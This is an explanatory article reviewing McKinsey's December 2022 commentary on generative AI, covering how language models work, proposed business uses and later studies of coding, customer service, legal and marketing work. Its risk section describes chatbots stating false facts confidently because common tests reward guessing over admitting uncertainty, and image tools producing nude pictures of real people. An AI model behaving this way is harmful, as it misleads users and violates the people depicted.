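# "Generative AI Is Here": McKinsey's December 2022 article on ChatGPT and business

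## The article and its account of what generative models can do

McKinsey's *Generative AI is here* is an article of about 1,400 words for business executives about ChatGPT and similar software. Michael Chui, Roger Roberts and Lareina Yee, three partners at the consulting firm, published it in December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a request. The authors explain the technology, list some business uses and risks, and suggest first steps. They give no dollar estimates. McKinsey published its well-known estimate, in trillions of dollars a year, in June 2023.

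### The authors and their firm

McKinsey (2022), a report on technology trends that the same three people wrote that August, listed Chui as a partner at the McKinsey Global Institute, Roberts as a partner, and Yee as a senior partner and chair of the McKinsey Technology Council, a group of the firm's senior leaders who follow new technologies. The Institute is McKinsey's research arm. According to McKinsey's *MGI has aided decision making on critical issues*, the firm set it up in 1990 to study economic, political and social issues that mattered to its clients.

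McKinsey also sells AI work, mainly through a unit called QuantumBlack, which Fortune (2025) described as the firm's AI arm. QuantumBlack began as a London start-up and became part of McKinsey in 2015, according to Innovations of the World. It then had 45 people, 11 of them data scientists. Ten years later, it had more than 40 offices and hundreds of client projects a year, according to McKinsey's *A decade of innovation*. The web page of the December 2022 article includes an invitation to learn more about QuantumBlack between the list of risks and the advice to executives. When the British trade body techUK reprinted roughly the first third of the article in April 2023, it listed Roberts, Yee and Chui (2023) as guest bloggers for "McKinsey QuantumBlack". This doesn't make the article wrong, but a firm that sells help with a technology gains when executives believe that the technology is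 important and hard to manage alone, and the article encourages both beliefs.

The article is dated 20 December 2022. Eponymous Pickle's *McKinsey on ChatGPT* (2023), a blog post from the following month, reproduces the header of McKinsey's page with that date and the label "Commentary". McKinsey's *10 must-read insights you might have missed in December* lists the article first. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November, so the authors had at most 20 days with it. The "Commentary" label is fair because the article reports no survey, data set or method.

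McKinsey had also changed its emphasis quickly. In its August report, it had named 14 leading technology trends, including Web3, quantum technologies and immersive reality, but not generative AI. It mentioned generative models as an example under "applied AI", suggesting that product developers might use them to make 3-D visuals for software simulations. In an interview about the report, McKinsey asked for predictions for the next year, and Chui answered that "the names of the trends aren't going to shift so much." In the same interview, Roberts said he thought people were underrating new tools for writing and testing software. Those tasks became one of the main uses of generative AI.

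### An opening paragraph from ChatGPT

"Generative AI Is Here" opens with a paragraph written by ChatGPT. The article's three authors had asked it for an introduction, in McKinsey's style, to an article on how transformative generative AI would be for business. In four sentences, ChatGPT wrote that generative AI could be a "game-changer," that it creates original content by learning from existing data, that it could raise efficiency and cut costs by automating tasks people used to do, and that businesses that use it well will probably gain an advantage over competitors. The authors called the result "Not perfect but overwhelmingly impressive." They added that one prompt had been enough to persuade them and many executives they knew, that more than a million people had logged in within five days, and that users were regularly told to come back later because OpenAI's servers were overloaded.

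The paragraph is good evidence that ChatGPT could write fluent prose in a recognizable corporate style, which was new to most readers in December 2022. It is hardly any evidence of accuracy, because the prompt already contained the conclusion that generative AI would be transformative, and the paragraph has no name, number or example that could turn out to be false. Further down, the article reports that ChatGPT got facts wrong in a short biography. A month later, McKinsey's *What is generative AI?* (2023), an explainer for general readers, also included a cheerful description of the technology by ChatGPT and praised its grammar, tone and flow, which are all matters of style.

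ChatGPT's paragraph also differs in substance from the rest of the article, because it attributes the gains to automating work people used to do, while the authors mainly emphasize helping people do that work.

### From training data to an answer

"Generative AI Is Here" explains the technology in only a few sentences, using the idea of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks with little further training. Text models like the one behind ChatGPT go through roughly the following steps.

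To train the model, a developer first gathers a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and sets a neural network (in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to give the words that actually came next a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next words. McKinsey's explainer contrasts this "self-supervised" method with an older one, in which people labeled examples by hand to train a model for one job, such as classifying social media posts as positive or negative. A network trained to predict recipes, contracts and computer code picks up patterns from all of them, which is why it can do many different tasks.

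The second step is adaptation. A newly trained model continues whatever text it receives, which may not answer a question. To make a usable chatbot, OpenAI trained its model further on human judgments. Arthur D. Little's *My kids have replaced me with ChatGPT*, an article by another consultancy, describes the process. People held conversations with the model and ranked its responses. OpenAI built a second model, called a "reward model", from those rankings, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scored highly. Companies can also adapt a model in more modest ways. In an example from McKinsey's explainer, a user shows the model how headlines relate to the data on existing slides, then gives it new data and asks for a headline. GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant that the December article mentions beside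 ChatGPT, was also built on an adapted model. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, told Computer Weekly that it used Codex, a variant of the GPT model.

A user types a request, called a prompt, in ordinary language. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The software adds that piece to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating the process until the answer is complete. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can give different answers. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, which the article also mentions, instead start from random noise and remove it in stages until a picture that fits the request is left.

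Under the older method, each new task needed its own labeled examples and a specialist to train a model on them. With a foundation model, the next task may need only a differently worded request. McKinsey therefore called the technology "accessible to all", including developers without machine-learning skills and "in some cases" people with no technical background, and expected companies to build new applications much faster. This was right about using the models, and "in some cases" was if anything too cautious, since ChatGPT already required only typing. Building such models was out of the question for all but the largest companies, according to McKinsey's explainer, which put the cost of training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, at several million dollars. The article therefore describes the access that a customer has. Checking a model's output is also harder than requesting it. A manager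 who can't program can get a program from ChatGPT in a minute and still have no idea whether it works.

"Generative AI Is Here" gives two examples of the range of tasks one kind of model could handle. GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, had translated text, and scientists had used an earlier version of GPT to create new protein sequences. The second example is much more surprising, but a protein is a chain of chemical units that researchers write as a string of letters, and a method for predicting text can work on those strings too. The article doesn't name the scientists or the model, or report whether anyone made the proteins and found that they had any function.

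### The work that machines had left alone

The article's central argument is historical. More than a decade earlier, McKinsey had sorted economic activity into production, transactions and interactions, and examined how far technology had changed each. Machines had transformed production, starting with the Industrial Revolution. Transactions had gone through many rounds of new technology and, more recently, considerable automation. Interaction work, McKinsey's term for work that involves dealing with other people and using judgment, had changed least. McKinsey's authors expected generative AI to change that by doing such work in a way that came close to human behavior, "in some cases, imperceptibly". They added that people would stay involved, and that in many cases the tools were most powerful when combined with human work.

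McKinsey had been working on this idea for 25 years. In 1997, McKinsey Quarterly's *A revolution in interaction* defined interactions as the work of finding, coordinating with and monitoring the other party in any exchange of goods, services or ideas. That definition is broad enough to cover both a routine bank payment and a merger negotiation. In 2005 Yee co-wrote a McKinsey Quarterly article that separated the two, *The next revolution in interactions*. It divided jobs into transformational (making things), transactional (routine exchanges) and tacit (work that depends on judgment and experience), and argued that technology could support people doing tacit work but not replace them. It also argued that companies should gain a longer-lasting advantage by making their most talented workers more productive, because rivals would find this harder to copy. For 30 years companies had automated,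 reorganized or outsourced production and clerical jobs, and their rivals had soon copied them and wiped out the advantage.

By 2012 the labels for types of work had become production, transaction and interaction. McKinsey Quarterly's *Preparing for a new era of work* described how companies had extended automation and outsourcing from factory floors to offices, applying them to whatever work they could standardize or script, while jobs requiring extensive human interaction stayed "largely untouched". McKinsey's *Reorganizing skilled professionals* (2017), which still recommended that article as a classic, described the work of doctors, engineers, copywriters, investment bankers and lawyers as "relatively hard to automate".

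"Generative AI Is Here" doesn't give the title of the earlier article it refers to, but it is probably the 2012 article rather than the 2005 one. The three labels match the 2012 article exactly, and "more than a decade ago" would be an odd way to refer to something 17 years old. Yee was an author of the 2005 article, which would make "we" literally true of at least one of the 2022 authors. If the reference is to the 2012 article, "we" would mean the firm. The choice makes little difference here, since both articles left this kind of work to people.

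"Generative AI Is Here" departed from that position without saying so. The clearest example is copywriting, which McKinsey listed in 2017 as work that was hard to automate. In December 2022, marketing text came first on the list of things generative AI was already producing. McKinsey was right that something had shifted, but its description of the shift has some problems.

One problem is that "Generative AI Is Here" uses customer service as its example of interaction work. A good part of customer service follows a script, and the 2012 article had classed scripted work as transactions. Automated chat windows were common on company websites well before ChatGPT. Because customer service sits near the border between the two categories, progress there is weak evidence of progress in negotiation, management or medical consultation. Another problem is that much of what generative AI does well isn't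 interaction in any ordinary sense. Writing code and drawing package designs take judgment, but a person can do either alone. "Generative AI Is Here" partly addresses this by treating creativity as a second new area, next to interaction.

The same tool can both help workers and replace them, although the article treats these as alternatives and favors helping. If software lets each member of a support team handle twice as many customers, it helps all of them, but the company then needs half as many people unless the number of inquiries grows. Whether it grows depends on demand, prices and what managers decide to do, none of which the article discusses. Within six months, McKinsey had sharply raised its estimate of how much knowledge work existing technology could in theory automate.

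The 2005 article's reasoning also gives grounds to doubt the optimism of 2022. Yee and her co-authors expected gains in tacit work to last because competitors would struggle to copy them, but competitors can easily subscribe to the same chatbot. If the gain comes from the tool, ChatGPT's promise of "a significant competitive advantage" looks weak by the firm's own earlier logic. A company could still gain a large advantage, but it would have to come from data, staff or organization that let it do things with the tool that its rivals can't.

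### Learning from users

"Generative AI Is Here" could mislead readers about how the systems produce new content. It says the technology draws on its inputs, meaning training data and the user's prompt, and also on "experiences", meaning interactions with users that help it "learn" new information and what is correct or incorrect. The quotation marks around "learn" are McKinsey's own and suggest some unease, which the article doesn't explain. The sentence also conflates two processes that work very differently.

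McKinsey's explainer describes tools that write something and then "respond to criticism" to improve it. ChatGPT can do this because the software feeds the earlier messages in a conversation back into the model along with each new one. The billions of numbers inside the model do not change. If an employee tells ChatGPT that her company's financial year starts in July, it will probably get this right for the rest of that conversation, but the correction will not carry over to a colleague's new conversation.

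The other process is retraining. A developer can collect conversations or ratings, select some of them and train the model further, which changes its numerical parameters for every user. *Dawn of the dialogue*, an academic article on the spread of chatbots, refers to this process when it predicts that language models "will learn from us", with developers using human feedback to fine-tune them for particular fields, reduce poor output and make them follow policies. But the developer decides which data to use and when to retrain. Much of the feedback comes from people it has recruited to rate answers, and an ordinary user's correction may never be used.

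A product can appear to learn from a user even when its underlying model does not change. Dohmke told Computer Weekly that Copilot starts with no information about a programmer and over time "learns what you accept or reject". Software can produce this effect by keeping a record of the user's choices and adding it to later prompts. Chatbot makers have since added memory features that work in a similar way. The article's claim is therefore correct if it refers to a product and the company behind it over a period of months. It is wrong as an account of what happens when someone corrects ChatGPT, and an executive who took it literally might expect errors to disappear as staff pointed them out.

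### Creativity

"Generative AI Is Here" was more carefully worded on creativity. It said that computers "can now arguably exhibit creativity" and that people would go on arguing over dinner about whether the word really applied. McKinsey's explainer used more reserved wording a month later, saying that the models "can appear to be 'creative'" because they combine patterns from a vast amount of training data and include random elements that vary the results. Both descriptions fit the same behavior, and the choice between them depends on what creativity requires, so the firm had not exactly changed its mind.

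Psychologists commonly call a product creative if it is both new and useful or valuable. By that standard, it doesn't matter how the product was made, and a recombination of old material can qualify, as a good deal of human work does. Someone who thinks creativity also takes intention or experience will reject the claim however good the output gets. By the first standard, the article's protein sequences make a much better case than its opening paragraph, which ChatGPT wrote. The paragraph was new only in that nobody had written those exact sentences before; its ideas were standard, which is more or less what ChatGPT was prompted to write. A researcher can check whether a protein sequence is new by comparing it with databases of known proteins, and whether it is useful by testing it in a laboratory.

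"Generative AI Is Here" then falls back on a claim that "most would likely agree" with, that the tools will release more creativity into the world by giving people "starter ideas". This is the claim that matters for a business, and it doesn't depend on settling the definition. It is empirical, but the article offers no evidence for it. Testing it would mean giving one group of people suggestions from a model and another group none, then having judges rate the results without knowing which group produced them. The judges would need to rate each group's ideas as a set as well as individually, because a model can improve each person's idea while making the ideas more alike. A company that wants 50 different product concepts from 50 employees would then be worse off, even though each employee had done better work.

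## The uses it listed for each part of a company

After explaining the technology, "Generative AI Is Here" lists applications that McKinsey's authors had started to see in five business functions, or types of activity inside a company. The list is headed "Business uses abound", and an exhibit gives further examples. Each entry describes what the software would produce in only a phrase or two. The second column of the table below gives these proposed uses. The other two columns describe how tools of each kind generally work, which the article left out.

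| Function | What the authors proposed | What the model receives and returns | What a person has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and sales | Personalized marketing, social media and technical sales content; assistants for particular businesses, such as retailers | Receives a brief, product facts and perhaps a customer's past purchases. Returns text, images or video | Claims about the product, prices, fit with the brand |
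| Operations | Task lists for carrying out an activity efficiently | Receives a description of the job and any manuals. Returns a sequence of steps | Missing steps, wrong order, safety |
| IT and engineering | Writing, documenting and reviewing code | Receives a request and the existing code. Returns new code, an explanation or a list of faults | Whether the code works, is secure and does what users need |
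| Risk and legal | Answering complex questions from large collections of legal documents; drafting and reviewing annual reports | Receives a question and documents. Returns an answer or a draft, ideally with citations | Whether each cited source exists and supports the point |
| Research and development | Faster drug discovery, through better understanding of diseases and discovery of chemical structures | Receives data on a disease or the desired properties of a molecule. Returns a hypothesis or a candidate structure | In the laboratory, whether the molecule works and is safe |

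Customer service isn't one of the five entries, although the article uses it just before the list as its example of interaction work. Some of the best evidence on generative AI in ordinary workplaces has since come from customer service.

### Writing and reviewing code

Researchers have measured AI's effect on programming for longer than its effect on most other office work. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested code as a programmer typed. They ran the experiment in May and June 2022, half a year before McKinsey's article. They hired 95 freelance programmers, gave Copilot to 45 of them at random, and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Programmers finished when their code passed 12 automatic checks. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average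 and the others took 161, a 55.8% reduction in time that more than doubled output per hour.

Several features of the experiment favored the tool. The server was a toy that didn't have to handle network traffic. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, and nobody measured the quality of the code beyond the 12 checks. The averages cover only the 70 people who finished, and the margin of error runs from 21% to 89%. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. A small, self-contained job with a ready-made test is close to the best case for a code generator, whereas most company programmers work on large programs that other people are also changing.

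*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one such company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests per engineer that made it into the firm's software. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for checking before it joins the main program. In records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

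That figure includes everything else that changed at the firm in those months. To isolate the effect of the AI tools, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared that with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The gain was about 12% at first and grew as people used the tools more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over time. They may be right, but the estimates vary widely, and the developers chose when to start. AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which is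 discouraging for a company whose main systems are old.

McKinsey's entry also included reviewing code, where the firm's habits changed most. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented less often when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slow damage, because a team can keep hard-to-maintain code for years before replacing it.

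A pull request is several steps away from a product that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later steps in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools spanned three generations: autocomplete like the early Copilot, agents that edit code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. With all three, developers recorded 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of newly launched apps did not rise in any of them.

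The researchers' explanation is that people still do the later steps, such as reviewing changes and launching products, at about the old speed. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Suppose that one stage of production combines an amount of code, C, with an amount of human effort, H, and gives them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

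Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, then Y is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are.

"Writing code" was therefore a sound suggestion, but a company gets the full benefit only if it also speeds up checking, testing and launching. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from MIT's business school, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and move people toward the end of the process. Even the gain in writing code isn't guaranteed. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial by Becker and others in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. That result may already be out of date, because the gains Demirer and colleagues estimate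 grow with each generation of tools.

### Customer service

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American firms in text chats of about 40 minutes. The company introduced its AI assistant mainly in the fall and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT.

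The assistant's maker built it on GPT-3 and trained the model further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those by the best workers. The chats were labeled by results, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. During a live chat, the assistant showed the worker suggested replies and links to internal documents. The worker could use, edit or ignore them, and the customer saw only what the worker sent. If the assistant had too little training data on a subject, it offered no suggestion.

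Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions, so members of the same team got access to the tool at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each worker's change in output with that of coworkers who did not yet have it. Access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%, or 0.30 on a base of just under two. A simpler comparison gave 24%, partly because the workers who got access were already better. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed.

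The less skilled and less experienced workers gained most, solving about 30% more problems per hour. After two months in the job, people with the assistant did as well as people without it who had been there for more than six months. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. Less skilled workers probably gained more because the assistant passes on habits that the best workers already have. Some of the gain seems to be real learning, because during software outages, when the suggestions stopped, people who had used the assistant still did better than they had before they got it.

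The best workers nevertheless followed the suggestions more and more over time. If they stop working out their own answers, there will be less data for training the next version of the system, and a manager who tracks only chats per hour will not notice.

These results support the claim in "Generative AI Is Here" that such tools were often strongest in combination with people. They don't show that the combination works better than software alone, because customers in this study never dealt with the software alone. The researchers also had no data on wages or the company's overall demand for workers, so they could not tell whether the company ended up needing fewer people.

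### Legal work

ChatGPT could not by itself do what McKinsey called "pulling from vast amounts of legal documentation" in December 2022. Software usually does this through retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt for the model to answer from. Without that step, the model relies on patterns from its training and may cite a case that doesn't exist.

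Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomized trial of a retrieval tool called Vincent and of o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 law students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analyzing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Vincent did not increase the number of invented facts. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 cut law students' time by 22% on average but improved their work only modestly. The clear gain in quality was new, though the two experiments used different measures.

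Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for a task that courts face every day. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, often over a debt. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The assistant goes through the case file, which averages about 55 pages, recommends whether each requirement is met, and highlights the quotation or table behind the recommendation. In a test with 66 law students, those using it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement, with the biggest gains on requirements that meant searching through many pages. The highlighting is the important part of the design because a reviewer who can see the evidence at once has less reason to accept a recommendation on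 trust.

A model can give unreliable answers even when it has the right documents. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes an exploratory test in which experienced defense lawyers put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents its user supplies. The tool had relevant briefs, but the lawyers still found problems in 66% of its answers, including missed nuances of the legal context. The paper also warns that case details sent to a commercial model may lose attorney-client privilege, which would worry a company's own lawyers too.

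Longer assignments are harder still. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an October 2026 evaluation of AI agents on legal tasks in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter. It also reports that, among lawyers with private employers, the proportion whose employer was not in the legal-services industry grew considerably in the 2010s but barely moved between 2019 (28.7%) and 2024 (29.0%). The shift toward in-house lawyers therefore came before generative AI, and by 2024 there was little sign that the technology had restarted it. None of these experiments covered annual reports, the other half of McKinsey's entry. A draft report needs a different kind of check, against the company's accounts.

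### Marketing

Marketing copy is very easy to generate but hard to value, because an advertisement succeeds only if it changes what customers do. A developer can try to account for this by training a model further on past social media posts and data on how users engaged with them, an option Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention. This should make the model better at attracting attention, but posts that attract attention may not increase sales.

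Companies took up the suggestion. According to CMSWire's *Marketing, Customer Care Top List of Generative AI Use Cases*, personalized marketing was among the uses that companies reported most often in McKinsey's 2023 survey. This is evidence of adoption, but companies can adopt a tool well before it produces results.

An experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble comes closer to measuring an effect. National Law Review's *Cybernetic Teammate* (2025) reports that the experiment involved 776 professionals, and that individuals with AI performed about as well as two-person teams without it. Marketers who used AI produced more technically informed solutions, according to PYMNTS's *The Cybernetic Teammate*. The software apparently gave them some of the help they would have had from a technical colleague. But the participants were solving business problems, and the comparison with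 two-person teams doesn't show how many more products an advertisement would sell. Researchers from Procter & Gamble also helped lead the work.

The evidence on the writing itself is mixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which people finished professional writing tasks, such as reports and delicate emails, about 40% faster with AI. It also reports that using the model as a "ghostwriter", which does most of the writing, can lower the quality of skilled creative workers' output because they stay too close to the model's first version. As in customer service, the best workers have the least to gain and may do worse with AI. An experienced copywriter might do better to write the first draft and ask the model for criticism.

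A company can test how well a model's email works commercially by sending it to a random group of customers and a copywriter's version to the rest, then comparing purchases and complaints.

### Operations and drug discovery

"Generating task lists" is the vaguest of the five entries, and the article cites no test of it. Elsewhere, the article suggests that a model could "theorize on the reason for a production error". In both cases the text takes almost no effort to produce, and its value depends on what the staff do next. A list that leaves out one safety check could be worse than no list, and a worker who knows the job well enough to spot the gap may not have needed the list. A proper test would give generated lists to some crews and the usual instructions to others, then count hours, mistakes and accidents rather than just ask workers whether they liked the lists.

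For research and development, "Generative AI Is Here" listed drug discovery, where checking takes longest. A model can propose thousands of chemical structures in a day. Chemists then have to make the promising ones and test them in cells and animals, and doctors have to test the few survivors in people, which takes years. The point about bottlenecks in software applies even more strongly here, since faster proposals do little for the later stages unless they are also better, so that fewer fail.

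Generative AI can also save drug companies a lot of time on paperwork. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that a tool called AutoIND cut drafting time by about 97% for applications to test new drugs in people. That figure covers only first drafts, and experts still have to correct the terminology and check that nothing is missing. This helps a research department, but it is much closer to McKinsey's entry on annual reports than to its entry on chemical structures, and it doesn't affect whether the drug works.

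### What the list left out

"Generative AI Is Here" did not estimate the size of any of these uses, rank them, or name a company that had tried one. An executive could not tell from the list whether to begin with code or with annual reports. Ranking the uses would have required at least a rough idea of how many hours each task takes, how easily a person can check the result, and how much harm a mistake does. Code and support chats are easy to check, because a programmer can run a test and a support worker reads each reply before sending it. Better evidence came early the next year, in papers on the Copilot experiment and the software company's support assistant. Researchers had finished the experiment, and the company had introduced the assistant, well before December 2022.

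Sorting the uses by department also hid how much they had in common. McKinsey's *Unpacking the state of AI*, a later set of slides, sorted them by what the model does, into content synthesis, coding, customer engagement and content generation. An advertisement and the first draft of an annual report would fall in the same group, and a company could use some of what it learned from checking one to check the other.

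The largest omission was agents that carry out long tasks. In every entry on the list, the software produces a piece of content or an answer and a person decides what to do with it. With an agent, the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action until the task is done. The omission is understandable, since Copilot was then only completing code as people typed. The entry on task lists came closest, but it described a list for staff to follow, whereas an agent can write its own list and work through it.

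This changed the job of checking AI-written code. An early Copilot user accepted or rejected a few lines at a time. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests at the firm that He and colleagues studied, based on the firm's own labels. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review as in early 2025.

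## The risks it named and the advice it gave executives

After listing uses for the technology, McKinsey's article tells executives to proceed "with an abundance of caution", gives five warnings and suggests first steps. The warnings concern risks to companies that use the tools, not large-scale dangers from AI.

### False answers

The article first warned about hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. The authors had seen ChatGPT write a short biography with several errors, including the wrong university. They added that ChatGPT had no built-in way to flag errors to the user.

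Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ran almost the same test in May 2025. They asked three popular chatbots, with web search off, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None got the title or the year right, and two named the wrong university. The paper explains such errors in two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can pick up from many examples, but a birthday follows none. If the training text rarely or never mentions a person's birthday, many dates will look about equally plausible. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task, because it gives every statement a probability, and a researcher can count those above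 some threshold as valid. Suppose that a model misjudges a share *m* of statements in a test where half are valid and half are false. When it writes, its error rate is then at least

2*m* − (two corrections, both usually small)

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

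Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points and honesty is worth zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Their remedy is to announce a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

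*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose three points on average by answering. The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but the paper doesn't train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinates less. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in spreading the blame to the whole field's tests.

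The paper also gives a reason to qualify McKinsey's claim about signaling errors. ChatGPT didn't warn its users, but Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity partly predicts whether its answer is correct. Some of the information needed for a warning may therefore have already been present in ChatGPT's internal activity.

Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper show that a model can give far fewer wrong answers if it declines more questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions chosen to be hard, OpenAI's o4-mini model answered 75% of questions wrongly and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. The two models answered almost the same share correctly, 24% and 22%. Newer models have since replaced both, and neither error rate applies generally because the rate depends heavily on the questions. A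 company would learn more by testing a model on a few hundred of its own past questions with known answers.

### Nude avatars

The second warning is that filters were not yet good enough to catch inappropriate content. People had uploaded ordinary photos of themselves to an avatar app and received nude pictures. The article doesn't name the app, but it was almost certainly Lensa. On 10 December 2022, ten days before the article's date, Business Insider's *Lensa AI's owner says the company's face-changing tech can be tricked* (2022) reported that some users had received nude images of themselves without trying to. Jezebel described an account in Wired by Olivia Snow, a research fellow at UCLA, who found that the app sometimes made nude images from headshots alone, and did so even with photos from her childhood.

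Lensa used Stable Diffusion, according to Miltner (2024), an academic paper on the app. Its developers had trained the model on pictures from the web, where images of women are often sexualized, and it could reproduce that pattern even when users didn't ask for it. A filter is usually separate software that checks the prompt or the finished picture, so Lensa's problem began in the model, before the filter failed. The case therefore illustrates McKinsey's third warning, about bias, as well as its second.

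The number of images made the problem worse. One customer interviewed in *‘Magic’ AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm* (O'Brien, 2022) paid $5.99 for 100 pictures. If one picture in a thousand is unacceptable, and the faults are independent, almost 10% of customers who order 100 will get at least one unacceptable picture.

Large providers now commonly filter both requests and results, but serious failures continue. In January 2026, regulators in several countries investigated xAI after its chatbot, Grok, edited photos of real people to undress them at users' request. Lensa is probably the more useful example for an ordinary company, because its customers had asked for nothing improper. Testing a product only against deliberate misuse would miss this kind of fault, so a team also needs to run thousands of ordinary requests and check the results.

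### Bias from training data

McKinsey covered bias in two short sentences without an example, saying only that the systems draw on huge amounts of data that might include unwanted biases. A model learns to associate groups of people with jobs or traits the same way it learns any other pattern in text. Developers try to correct these associations in later training, but they can correct too little or too much.

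The direction of a language model's bias in hiring is hard to predict. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington had three language models match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested several leading chatbots with realistic details about the employer added to the prompt. Those models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. The two studies used different kinds of model, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that a company can't infer the direction of the bias from general knowledge about training data, and has to submit the same résumé to its own system under different names and compare the results.

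### A company's own norms

The fourth warning was that a general model doesn't reflect a particular company's norms and values. The authors wrote that adapting it would take technical expertise and computing power that some companies might not have. This is slightly at odds with their earlier statement that developers could adapt foundation models to many tasks with little extra training.

Microsoft researchers had already published a cheaper method in 2021, low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, instead of changing a whole table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million, the method can train two smaller tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

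Many companies can now use a model without training it. The model behind ChatGPT in 2022 could take in roughly 3,000 words at once, including its own answer. Leading models can now take in hundreds of thousands, so a company can include its style guide, refund policy and examples of good replies with every request. Building the surrounding software has become easier too. In McKinsey's latest annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

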